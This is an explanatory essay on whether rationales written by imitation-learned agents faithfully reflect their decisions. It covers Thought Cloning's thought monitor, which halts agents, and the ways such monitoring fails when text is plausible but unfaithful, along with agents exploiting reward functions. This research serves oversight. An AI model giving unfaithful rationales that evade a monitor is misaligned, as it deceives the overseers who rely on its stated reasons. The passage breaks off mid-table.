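# Do written rationales make imitation-learned agents more interpretable, or only more capable?

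## Agents that write a reason before they act

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It might steer a character through a simulated maze, move a robot arm, plan the path of a car or operate a computer. Some agents write a short text before each action, such as "the cup is on the left, so I reach left". Researchers call this text a thought, a reasoning trace, a reasoning chain or a chain-of-thought. The word *rationale* covers all of these.

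The agents learn to imitate both the actions and the stated reasons of a demonstrator, which may be a person or a program that already solves the task. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) claims that this training improves performance, because thinking in language helps the agent plan and cope with new situations. It also claims that people can read the agent's thoughts, and so can find out why something goes wrong, correct the agent by correcting its text, or stop it before it does harm. Its example is a car that writes that it will run a red light to get its passenger to the store. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), the works that introduced robot policies of this design also present the reasoning as text a person can read and edit to correct the robot.

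A score can show whether writing a rationale improves an agent's performance. It is harder to check whether the rationale helps a reader understand the agent, because that depends on how the text is connected to the action, which a score does not measure.

### Learning by copying

An agent's *policy* is the function that turns its observations into actions. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but then they need to specify an action for every situation. They can also write a reward function and let the agent find actions that earn a lot of reward, but good reward functions are hard to write, agents exploit bad ones, and a robot that experiments freely can break things. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives these problems as reasons to show the robot what to do instead. Learning a policy from demonstrations is called *imitation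 learning*.

The simplest of them is *behavioural cloning*. The training data are recordings of the demonstrator, stored as pairs of an observation o and the action a that followed. Training adjusts the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's actions are from the demonstrator's. When the actions come from a short list, a common loss is −log p(a|o). It is zero when the model gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

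This is ordinary supervised learning, the procedure used to train a network to label photographs. It has a weakness here that is mostly absent in photo labelling, because the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. A small error leads the policy into situations the demonstrator never encountered, where it makes more errors that compound the first. Gammelli and colleagues call the mismatch between the training situations and the later ones *covariate shift*.

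Behavioural cloning also takes no account of causes. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking rather than its cause.

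The car is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduced the problem in several simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the agent's previous action to its observations. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy without it, but scored worse when it played the game. So a policy can copy demonstrations well by relying on the wrong cues, and you can't detect this from its loss on recorded data.

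Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that must take in images and a natural-language instruction and that directly generates control commands. This excludes systems in which a model only chooses among ready-made skills. RT-1, which learned from 130,000 recorded episodes of 700 tasks, and its successor RT-2 are central to the paper's history of the field. RT-2 began as a model trained on images and text from the internet, and was then trained further on a mixture of web data and robot recordings. This approach has since become standard. Behavioural cloning applies directly to VLAs. As *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes it, the model learns a distribution over actions, given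 the observation and the task prompt, that matches the behaviour of expert demonstrators.

A policy built this way starts with a good deal of knowledge about objects and words. It can also use a model that already writes fluent English, so adding rationales takes little work and readers find them easy to believe.

### Adding the reasons

Behavioural cloning trains on pairs of an observation and an action. An agent that writes a rationale before acting needs rationales in its training data too, so each moment of the recording becomes a triple of an observation o, a rationale r and an action a. In Hu and Clune's notation, a demonstration is a mission stated in plain language, followed by a sequence of these triples. In their example from the video game Minecraft, the rationale might be that the player needs wood for a shelter before night comes, and the actions take the player to a tree.

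The loss gets a second term. For a single step, and leaving out the mission and the history, it looks like this:

loss = −α log p(r|o) − log p(a|r,o)

The left-hand term is small when the agent gives high probability to the demonstrator's words. The right-hand term is small when it gives high probability to the demonstrator's action, with the words now part of its input. The number α sets how much the words count relative to the action. Once training is over, the agent looks at the scene, writes a rationale, reads the scene and the rationale together, and picks an action. The probability that it produces a particular text and a particular action is therefore

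p(r,a|o) = p(r|o) p(a|r,o)

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) calls this arrangement *think-then-act*. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two random quantities, so on its own it establishes very little. The same rule also gives p(r,a|o) = p(a|o) p(r|a,o), which describes *decide-then-explain*, where the agent chooses the action and then writes a text to go with it. The two orders can produce exactly the same mix of texts and actions, so a person who sees only the finished pairs can't tell which order the agent used. But the order determines which one can influence the other, and in think-then-act the text can change the action.

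The rationale may not change the action, because the factor p(a|r,o) depends on the observation o as well as the rationale r. The part of the agent that picks the action can rely on the observation alone and ignore the rationale. This direct route from observation to action is called the *bypass*.

Hu and Clune's loss contains the bypass, because the action depends on the mission and all observations so far as well as on the current thought. The driving policies studied in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) also contain it, as do hierarchical robot policies, where a high-level part names a subtask and a low-level part chooses movements from the subtask and the camera image. Designers have a good reason to keep the bypass. The arm needs the cup's precise position, which "Pick up the cup" does not give. To close the bypass completely,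 designers would have to replace p(a|r,o) with p(a|r), so that the arm moves on the text alone. (Foutter and colleagues base their strictest definition of faithfulness on a chain of that form.) But access to the observations also lets the agent decide which cup to take without consulting what it has just written.

### Useful is one thing, faithful another

A rationale is *useful* if it improves the agent's performance and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the action. Foutter and colleagues, who call useful rationales "functional", treat these as separate properties. A rationale can have both, either one alone, or neither.

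In their example, a car finds a fallen tree across its lane. The car writes that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line permits a lane change, and it changes lanes for those reasons. Without the tree, it would have driven straight on. If the car would have stopped behind the tree without writing the rationale, then the rationale is both useful and faithful.

A robot arm that has learned to write down where objects are may grasp them better because practice at writing the positions taught its network to see them better. But if the arm reaches for the same spot whatever positions it writes, the rationale is useful without being faithful. Text can also help by giving the network more steps in which to compute. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that raised language models' accuracy by lengthening their reasoning without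 adding information, and another that replaced the reasoning steps with meaningless filler on algorithmic tasks.

The opposite case is an agent that misreads a scene, writes "the door is locked" in front of an open door, and turns away because of what it wrote. A reader can see from the text exactly why the agent failed, but the agent would have done better without writing it. Such agents may exist in practice. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* finds that explicit reasoning can make stronger VLAs worse. It also finds that text generated before the action has a strong causal influence on the decision, so a mistaken rationale can lead to a wrong action.

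A written rationale can leave an agent neither more interpretable nor more capable. This would be true of the car in the earlier example, which brakes when its dashboard light comes on, if it wrote "slowing down for the pedestrian" each time it braked and drove no better than it did without writing rationales.

That last text would convince most passengers, but a convincing explanation isn't necessarily faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper from research on language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from a third property, *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They think conflating the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but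 unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge. A correct explanation can also be unfaithful, as a definition by the researcher Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), makes explicit. A sound argument for the right answer shows something about the task, but the model may have reached that answer some other way.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on human-written explanations, produces the text. They say that plausibility dominates in such a system and nothing guarantees faithfulness. An agent that thinks before it acts has a different layout, but the term −log p(r|o) in its loss trains the writing in the same way, by rewarding the agent for producing the words the demonstrator would have produced in that situation. At best those words report the *demonstrator's* reasons. The ideal training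 data would be true statements about why this particular network does what it does, but nobody can supply them, because anyone who could write them would already understand the network. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about human supervision in general.

People have purposes beyond reporting when they explain themselves. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on the study of human explanation to list several: to improve one's own understanding, to show that one has understood, to teach, to assign blame, and to justify or persuade. On that account, plausibility is better seen as a goal of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. An agent that copies people's stated reasons copies explanations given for a mixture of all these purposes. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes a similar emphasis on plausibility in language models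 that explain their own answers. It suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithful explanations, and adds that most evaluations of such explanations measure plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. This applies to think-then-act agents too, even though the text comes first and the action part reads it. They point to attention, a mechanism inside neural networks that researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so if one counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would be rejected. The practical question is on which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough.

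### Into the text, and out of it

When an agent writes a rationale before it acts, the rationale is faithful if it both describes what actually led the agent to write it and gives a reason from which the action follows. Either condition can hold without the other.

A kitchen robot trained on demonstrations that nearly always had the cup on the left might write "I can see the cup on the left" out of habit, without using the camera, and then reach left because the text reads "left". Changing the word to "right" would make the arm go right, so the text controls the action. But the stated reason is false, because the robot would have written the same thing with the cup on the floor. The braking car can have the opposite problem. The words "pedestrian ahead" may come from the part of the image that shows the pedestrian, while the braking comes from the dashboard light.

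Bao and colleagues, and later Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) in *Correlation or Causation*, drew maps of this kind for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. In a *causal chain*, the instruction shapes the reasoning and only the reasoning shapes the answer. In a *common cause*, the instruction drives both, and the reasoning explains a belief the model already had without affecting the answer. In *full connection*, both routes to the answer are open, which these models' design allows by default. In *isolation*, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer. The same model can have different structures on different tasks. When Fu and colleagues put random errors into GPT-4's written working, its accuracy at multiplication fell from 82% to 4%, while its accuracy at addition stayed above 99%. Their experiments test what affects the answer, including the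 written reasoning, but not whether the reasoning accurately reports its own origins.

### Four ways to test a rationale

No one can observe a network's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary with the task and the model. Four kinds of test matter for agents that act.

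The easiest test is agreement, also called consistency, which compares the text with the action or with the scene. If the text reads "braking" and the car speeds up, the action did not follow from the text on that occasion. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a policy can write a fitting text and still compute its action without using it. Foutter and colleagues accordingly call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Bao and colleagues similarly note that answers disconnected from the reasoning are hard to spot until the two visibly conflict. Comparing the text with the scene shows whether the text is true, which isn't quite the same as whether it reflects the agent's internal state. An agent that mistakes a mug for a bowl and writes "bowl" is wrong about the scene but has reported its own state correctly.

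A removal test takes away the rationale and measures the change in performance. Deleting the text from a finished agent shows how much the agent relies on it, while training a second agent without rationales shows whether they were useful in the first place. A drop in performance after deletion is weak evidence that the rationale's meaning matters, since the agent may only be reacting to an unfamiliar gap in its input. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), a study of a robot policy called DeepThinkVLA, therefore replaces the rationale with gibberish as well as with an empty space. If neither replacement changes performance, the content of the text can hardly be steering the action.

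The most direct test of whether a rationale affects an agent's action is to change the rationale. The researcher holds the scene o fixed, replaces the rationale r with a different one, r′, and checks whether p(a|r′,o) differs from p(a|r,o). If the action also changes in the direction described in the new rationale, the rationale has what some call *actionability*, and a person can use it to steer the agent.

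Two experiments on the same policy, DeepThinkVLA, suggest different answers about whether its written reasoning controls its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* gave the policy a corrupted instruction but supplied the reasoning it would have written for the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. *When Reasoning Helps Action* changed single claims in the policy's reasoning, for instance from "grasp" to "release", and found that such edits do not move the action in the intended direction. Both results may hold if the policy can bypass its reasoning and act on what the camera shows. The recovery came on tasks where language alone determines the goal, so the camera could not supply what the text got wrong. A camera is more likely to show whether the gripper already holds something, which bears on whether to grasp or release.

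In a human prediction test, people read the rationale and predict what the agent will do. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a version called forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation but have no access to the model. This test comes closest to measuring what an overseer wants from a rationale. It provides little evidence about either link, though, because a rationale can help people predict an action even if it didn't cause the action. The test also needs a comparison group that sees only the scene, since people may predict just as well without the rationale.

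Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging explanations by how much they help people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon learn the pattern and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

None of the four can show by itself how the scene affects the text. To test that, a researcher has to change the scene and have the agent write again. For example, the researcher could remove the tree that the text gives as its reason and check whether the agent still cites it, or remove a dashboard light that the text never mentioned and check whether anything changes. These experiments are harder to run, especially outside a simulator.

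### The cup on the left or the right

A small example shows what these tests detect. A cup is equally likely to be on the left or right of a table. The demonstrator writes down which side it is on and then moves there, never making a mistake. Two policies are trained on the recordings, and both learn to write the side from the image. Policy A then moves to the side named in its text, regardless of the image, while Policy B moves to the side where the image shows the cup, regardless of the text.

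Policies A and B both copy the demonstrator's words and movements perfectly, so −log p(r|o) and −log p(a|r,o) are both zero. Text and action agree in every trial, so a person who reads the text predicts both policies' actions without error. When a researcher then changes the word "left" to "right" without moving the cup, A moves right but B still moves left.

Fu and colleagues would call A a causal chain and B a common cause. The two policies also challenge an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found beneath existing faithfulness tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. On every scene the demonstrator recorded, A and B write the same text and make the same move, but by different processes. One can rescue the assumption by counting the text as part of the input, since the policies make different moves once someone alters it, but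 then one has to alter the text to tell them apart.

Real agents make mistakes, which help distinguish the two policies. Suppose both policies name the correct side in their text 90% of the time. A follows its text, so its action is also right 90% of the time. Suppose the image reading that determines B's action is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of those in the text. B's text and action agree when both are right (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005), which is 86% of the time.

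| | Policy A, acts on its text | Policy B, acts on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Text names the correct side | 90% | 90% |
| Action goes to the correct side | 90% | 95% |
| Action agrees with the text | 100% | 86% |
| Action is correct after a person corrects every text | 100% | 95% |
| Share of wrong actions that clash with the text | 0% | 90% |

A is better for a reader who wants to predict what the agent will do next. It is also better for a supervisor who wants to correct the agent, because each correction to the text also corrects an action. Editing B's text has no effect on what the arm does.

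The bottom row shows the opposite. When A's action is wrong, its text is wrong in the same direction, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. When B moves to the wrong side, its text names the correct side nine times out of ten, and the mismatch reveals the error. But a mismatch is not a reliable sign of a wrong action, since about two thirds of mismatches occur when the action was right and the text was wrong. Even so, B's unfaithful text can help catch its errors, which A's faithful text can't do.

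The 86% figure assumes that errors in the text and errors in the action are independent. If both draw on the same flawed picture of the scene, they will tend to be wrong together, and B's agreement can be as high as 95%. Some overlap seems likely in a real network, where one vision system usually feeds both. A high agreement score may then mean that the action follows the text, or only that the two tend to be wrong in the same cases.

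Removing the text also affects the two agents unequally. A can then only guess, scoring 50%, while B stays at 95%. A relies on its rationale, but may well perform worse for having it. A policy trained on the same images without any text might well have learned to act as B does, which would beat A by five points.

As for which policy training will produce, the imitation loss alone does not decide. The rules that A and B follow give different actions only when the text names one side and the image shows the other. The demonstrator never made a mistake, so the recordings contain no such case, and any behaviour at all in those cases is compatible with a loss of zero. (A swapped word is therefore also an unfamiliar input. An agent may respond to it in some odd third way, which is a reason to read any single intervention with caution.)

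Once the policies make errors, the tie between them can break, but for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. Suppose that during training the action part reads the demonstrator's text, which is always correct. Then A's rule of following the word is never wrong, B's rule is wrong 5% of the time, and training favours A. If the action part reads the agent's own text instead, A's rule is wrong 10% of the time, and training favours B. Training favours whichever rule is more accurate, which may depend on the training schedule the engineer chose. To reward the link from text to action itself, the recordings would need cases where the demonstrator writes the wrong side and then moves there anyway, which a careful demonstrator doesn't do.

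## Thought Cloning: a grid-world agent that copies thoughts and actions

Hu and Clune made the clearest early case that one training method can make an agent both more capable and easier to understand. They taught an agent in a simulated maze to copy a demonstrator's thoughts as well as its actions, and compared its scores with ordinary behavioural cloning. They then tried using the thoughts to predict, stop, correct and debug the agent. The gain in performance is well supported, at least for this maze. The evidence on interpretability is more mixed, and all of it comes from an unusual demonstrator, a computer program whose reasons the researchers could read directly.

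### Copying a search

Thought Cloning had a precursor that used no words. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) pointed out that many demonstrations come from algorithms. For example, a program that solves a maze searches for a route before it outputs a move. Behavioural cloning trains an agent to reproduce only the move, while *procedure cloning* trains it to reproduce the search as well.

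In the maze experiments, the expert was breadth-first search, an algorithm that spreads outwards from the agent's cell until it reaches the goal and then traces the route back to find the first move. Each time the search spread, Yang and colleagues saved a snapshot of the grid, which marked the cells the search had visited and the moves that led there. A network learned to predict each snapshot x from the one before, starting from the maze o, and to read the action a off the last one:

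p(x,a|o) = p(x₀|o) p(x₁|x₀) … p(x_L|x_{L−1}) p(a|x_L)

The last factor does not contain o, so this agent has no bypass. Its move depends entirely on the final snapshot.

The agent reached the goal in 100% of mazes with new layouts. A behavioural-cloning agent solved nearly all of its training mazes but none of the larger new ones. Another agent learned to predict the snapshots as a side task but didn't use them to choose its move. The side task helped in small mazes but not in large ones, which suggests that the benefit came from acting on the copied search, not just from learning to reproduce it.

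Yang and colleagues could remove the bypass because the final snapshot contains the whole answer. In a set of miniature Atari games, however, their recordings covered only part of the expert's search, so they also let the later steps depend on the observation.

They also suggest asking human experts to explain the thinking behind their decisions. But unlike a snapshot of a search, which records how a move came about, a person's explanation is a report and can be wrong.

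### The maze and its solver

Hu and Clune used BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms joined by doors and containing coloured balls, boxes and keys. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it, and it can't see through walls or closed doors. It receives each cell as three numbers, which give the type of item, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked, so it doesn't have to interpret a camera image. It can turn, move forward, pick things up, drop them and operate doors.

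The experiments use BabyAI's hardest level, where a mission may combine several tasks. One mission in the training data is "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". Its demonstration takes 213 steps, mostly to search rooms.

BabyAI comes with a solver, a program that completes any mission using hand-written rules and an internal stack of plans. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the solver's internal state into short English phrases. If the solver is about to open a red door to search the room behind it, the thought is "open red door to explore". The phrase includes the purpose because the solver might open the same door for a different reason, such as to complete a mission that requires it.

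They generated a million demonstrations this way. To make the data a little more like real recordings, they gave every step a 1% chance of starting a burst of noise, made up of a random thought and one to six random actions.

The agent has two parts. A thought generator reads the mission, the observations so far and the earlier thoughts, and writes the next thought. An action generator reads the mission, the observations and the current thought, and picks an action. The loss is the sum of the two terms introduced earlier, with α set to 2, so the term for the words counts twice as much as the term for the action. (In practice the loss also contains a small term that encourages variety in the actions.)

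Early in training, the action generator reads the solver's thoughts instead of the agent's own, a technique called *teacher forcing*. The share of solver thoughts falls steadily from 100% to zero during training, so by the end the action generator reads only the agent's own thoughts.

As in the cup example, this schedule could affect how closely the action generator follows the text. The experiments do not track this.

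### Better scores, and what they are compared with

Hu and Clune trained each kind of agent five times and tested it on 512 new environments. The published version gives these success rates, with the standard deviation across the five runs:

| Agent | Parameters | Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million, with thoughts | 96.2% ± 0.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% ± 0.9 |
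| Behavioural cloning, more data | 20.6 million | 2 million | 91.4% ± 1.7 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9% ± 2.1 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network and more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% ± 1.0 |
| Thought Cloning's architecture, no training on thoughts | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% ± 12.4 |

Thought Cloning fails less than half as often as plain behavioural cloning (3.8% against 8.8%). Results vary so little between runs that every Thought Cloning run must have beaten every run of the plain agent. Giving the plain agent both extra parameters and extra demonstrations closes only 1.5 percentage points of the five-point gap.

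The most dramatic result, in the bottom row, is also the hardest to interpret. This agent has the same two parts as Thought Cloning but is never trained on the solver's thoughts. Its upper part passes numbers instead of words to the action generator, so that training can adjust those numbers to improve the actions. Hu and Clune call it "the closest and fairest control possible". However, it scores about 26 points below a plain network a quarter of its size, and its results vary widely from run to run. The 31-point gap between it and Thought Cloning may therefore mostly reflect how badly this architecture trains without guidance. Comparing Thought Cloning with the larger behavioural-cloning networks gives a better estimate of what the thoughts add, about four points.

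Thought Cloning also learns faster. Hu and Clune report that behavioural cloning needs orders of magnitude more training to match Thought Cloning's early results. But they used a learning rate ten times higher for Thought Cloning than for behavioural cloning, where they followed earlier BabyAI work. This may explain some of the difference in speed.

The thought generator and the action generator have separate weights, and only words pass between them. Learning to write thoughts therefore can't directly improve the action generator, the way it might if one network did both jobs. The thoughts most likely help because the action generator reads them, either while it is learning or while it is acting.

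Adding language to the training data does not guarantee a better agent. *Think Before You Act* (Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2023) trains a single policy that interleaves reasoning in language with actions, and it appeared at about the same time as Thought Cloning and used the same maze. Hu and Clune list its success rate as 85.2%, below plain behavioural cloning, even though it has an estimated 124 million parameters and a similar number of demonstrations with language. The architectures differ too much to say why.

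#### Harder missions

The advantage grows on missions unlike those in training. Hu and Clune measured difficulty by the number of steps the solver needs and by the complexity of the mission. A mission's complexity score is one point for each simple task, two for each task of placing one object next to another, and one for each constraint on the order. Missions in the training data average 84 steps and a complexity of 2.7.

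They then tested the agents on missions with a complexity of up to 9 points and on missions that take the solver more than 425 steps. The longest have a probability below 0.00006 of appearing in training. Thought Cloning beat behavioural cloning at every level of difficulty, by a statistically significant margin. After further training on the hard missions, it stayed ahead at every level except a complexity of 4, where both agents were already close to perfect.

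These missions are longer and more complicated, but they contain the same objects, doors and verbs, so the solver's phrases can still express every thought the agent needs. The results are good evidence that the agent can recombine familiar plans, but they don't show how it would handle an object that has no name in its training data.

### Reading the agent

Hu and Clune offer four pieces of evidence that the thoughts make the agent interpretable, and they test different things.

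#### Announcing actions

The *Future Action Declaration Score* is the share of non-navigation actions, such as picking up a key or opening a door, that the agent announces in its thoughts beforehand. The score is near perfect, both on missions like those in training and on much harder ones.

This tests agreement, so an agent that ignores its own text, like Policy B in the cup example, could also score well. The score also leaves out most of the agent's actions. In the 213-step demonstration above, only about 11 steps are pickups, drops or door operations, and the rest are turns and moves.

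The measure also checks only whether the agent announced the actions it performed. An agent that announces a pickup for thousands of steps and never performs it loses no points. To someone trying to predict the agent, those empty announcements matter as much as the unannounced actions.

The score also doesn't compare people who read the agent's thoughts with people who don't. An agent facing a closed door with an unexplored room behind it will probably open the door, and a person watching the grid might guess that without reading the thoughts.

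#### Stopping it in time

Hu and Clune call their second experiment *Precrime Intervention*. A monitor reads each thought and halts the agent if the thought contains a forbidden plan. In three separate tests, they forbade the agent to touch any red item, to pick up any ball, or to pick up the object it had been told to pick up. The third test is the hardest because the agent was trained to go for that object. In all three, halting the agent prevented almost all unsafe behaviour. The method needs no retraining, so a supervisor can change the list of forbidden actions at any time.

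This result also depends on the agent's text matching its actions, and the text must come early enough for a monitor to intervene. The thought doesn't have to cause the action, because a monitor could just as easily halt an agent whose text had no effect on its actions, as long as the two matched. The result is therefore more useful in practice than the declaration score, but no more informative about how the agent decides.

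The conditions also favoured monitoring. The solver's phrases name objects, colours and actions, so a forbidden plan is easy to spot, and training doesn't reward the agent for hiding one. The reported measure is the share of episodes in which unsafe behaviour occurred. It doesn't count unnecessary halts, so a monitor that halted every agent at the first step would score perfectly.

#### Supplying better thoughts

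The third experiment, an intervention, provides the strongest evidence of the four. Hu and Clune replaced the agent's own thoughts with the solver's and left the trained action generator unchanged. The agent's success became nearly perfect in almost all environments, including the hardest, where it had done less well with its own thoughts.

The action generator, missions and mazes were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must come from the text. This is what one would expect if the agent acts on what it writes, since an agent that ignored its text would have gained nothing. The result also shows that the agent is better at carrying out a good plan than at coming up with one. Hu and Clune draw the same conclusion and expect that training on far more human thought would remove this weakness.

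"Thought Cloning" also presents the result as evidence that people can steer the agent by correcting its thoughts. That is reasonable but goes somewhat beyond the experiment, because the solver supplied thoughts throughout the mission. A human supervisor would more likely correct a single thought and expect the agent to continue sensibly from there.

All of the injected thoughts were also correct, so the experiment can't show what happens when a thought conflicts with the mission or the grid. If the mission asks for the green key and someone changes the thought to "pickup blue key", the agent might follow the thought, follow the mission (which the action generator also reads) or waver between them. A supervisor who wants to overrule the agent needs to know which it will do.

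#### Finding a fault in training

The last piece of evidence is an anecdote from the agent's development. Hu and Clune at first used teacher forcing throughout training. The agent did well in training but often failed when tested, and its thoughts showed that it kept returning to the same wrong plans.

*Supplementary Material for Thought Cloning* (2023) describes an agent that must put a blue box and a green box next to a purple door. At step 53 the agent writes "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission". It keeps writing this until time runs out at step 2,880.

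The researchers realised that the agent had read only correct thoughts during training, so it had never practised recovering from a wrong one. When they switched abruptly from the solver's thoughts to the agent's own, the agent began to write nonsense such as "pickup door door", so they made the switch gradually instead. On the same mission, the agent trained this way has the same wrong thought at step 53, gives it up at step 131 to open a grey door and explore, and completes the mission at step 624.

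This shows that the thoughts were useful to the people building the agent, though it doesn't test faithfulness directly. The diagnosis led to a fix that worked, which is some evidence that the text described a real fault. Hu and Clune believe the problem would have been much harder to find from the actions alone, which seems plausible, though nobody tried to find it that way.

Only an agent with thoughts can have this fault, also, because plain behavioural cloning has no written plan to get stuck on and no teacher forcing of thoughts to get wrong. Here the thoughts helped the researchers fix a problem that adding thoughts had introduced.

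#### The untested half of each thought

None of the four experiments tests whether a thought accurately describes what led the agent to write it. A thought such as "open red door to explore" contains a plan (open the red door) and a purpose (to explore). The declaration score and the halting tests use only the plan, so the purpose, which gives the reason for the plan, was never checked.

Such a check would be fairly easy in BabyAI. A researcher could place the agent in front of a red door, change the mission from one that asks for the door to one that doesn't, and see whether its stated purpose changes from completing the mission to exploring. Hu and Clune have released their code, demonstrations and trained weights, so others could run this test on the original agent.

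### Recorded thoughts and added thoughts

The solver's thoughts come from the same internal state that determines its actions, so they describe it accurately by construction. An agent that copies these thoughts is copying the solver's real reasons, but it may still choose its own actions in some other way.

Few demonstrators have an internal state that anyone can translate into English. Hu and Clune hope to train future agents on internet videos of people who talk while they act, such as YouTube players who narrate their games. They expect some of the commentary to be noise, such as "please subscribe to my channel". They suggest filtering it out, and note that their agent learned well despite the noise in its own data.

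Off-topic remarks are easier to filter out than false explanations, though. Suppose a player says she is going to the trees for wood, when she actually turned that way because a monster appeared on the other side. A filter for off-topic remarks would keep this one, because it is relevant, fluent and consistent with what she does. The artificial noise doesn't resemble this kind of rationalisation either, because it pairs random thoughts with random actions rather than a sensible action with a sensible but false explanation.

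Hu and Clune acknowledge that an agent could inherit human flaws, including "false yet persuasive rationalizations". They answer that people can read the agent's thoughts and stop a flaw before it turns into an action. This works when the agent openly states a bad plan, but less well when it gives a false rationalisation, because the thoughts themselves are then unreliable.

Since people rarely narrate their work, many researchers have a language model write the thoughts after the demonstration. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) starts with recordings of people using a computer. For each step, it gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet the task, the earlier actions with their reconstructed thoughts, the screenshot and the action the person took, and prompts it for the "implicit thought process" behind that action. *Embodied-Reasoner* (2025) uses a similar method for an agent that searches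 for objects in simulated rooms. GPT-4o receives the history and the upcoming action, and writes a thought to place before that action. It can select from five styles of thinking, including "double verification", so a thought may describe a check that played no part in producing the action.

In both cases the labelling model already has the action when it writes the reason, but the agent trained on this data generates a thought before it acts.

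This should affect the two links differently. A thought written to fit a known action will nearly always agree with it, so an agent trained on such thoughts could get a very high declaration score. Its actions may even depend heavily on the text, because the text predicts the action so well in the training data. But the stated reason is the labelling model's guess, and the model will supply a purpose even if the person clicked on a menu out of habit.

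Live commentary could have the opposite weakness. A person who talks while acting may give sincere reasons, but late, out of order or mixed with other things. The words would then predict the actions less well, and training would do less to make the agent follow them. The solver's thoughts avoid both problems because they are accurate and exactly timed to its actions, so Hu and Clune's experiments are close to a best case for this kind of training.

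In the later *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) argue that annotations of thoughts at each step are rare and expensive. They instead show GPT-4o short clips of whole demonstrations, eight at a time, and ask it to write, as the agent, the thoughts that distinguish each clip from the others. This costs about two dollars for over 400 demonstrations. A second network learns to generate this "inner speech" from recent images, and the policy acts on both the inner speech and the current observation.

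Trivedi and colleagues also tested Thought Cloning itself and found that its performance fell by almost 40% when they removed the text of the mission. They conclude that it depends heavily on being told its goal. Both parts of the agent read the mission, so removing it also deprives the thought generator of what it needs to write a sensible plan. The drop therefore doesn't show that the thoughts contribute little. Hiding the mission from the action generator alone would be more informative, because the goal could then influence the action only through the thoughts.

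Trivedi and colleagues' own agent performs better than behavioural cloning. In a task where a robot arm aligns a box with a target, inner speech raises the success rate from 66% to 80% at the best settings. However, an agent that received a random vector in place of inner speech also beat plain behavioural cloning, though by less, so part of the gain doesn't depend on what the speech means. A person can steer the agent by writing its first piece of inner speech, but the speech that the agent generates for itself is harder to read because it is a list of numbers. They acknowledge that the link between those numbers and their meaning "remains opaque".

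## Embodied chain-of-thought: a robot arm that describes its plan

Hu and Clune could extract their demonstrator's reasons from a program, but recordings of people steering a robot arm contain only images and movements. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2025) used other AI models to write the missing rationales, then trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to produce a rationale before every action. On a real arm, it succeeded much more often than the same model without rationales, and people could correct it in plain language. But the reasons in its training data were a language model's guesses about movements that had already happened.

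### What the arm writes

Zawalski and colleagues built their method, *embodied chain-of-thought*, on OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters. They used Bridge V2, a large set of recordings of a small robot arm doing household tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. At each step, the policy receives a camera image and an instruction, then writes six kinds of information followed by the action.

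The examples in this table follow a trace from *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues). The policy that produced the trace learned from the same kind of labels on the same kind of arm.

| What the policy writes | Example |
|---|---|
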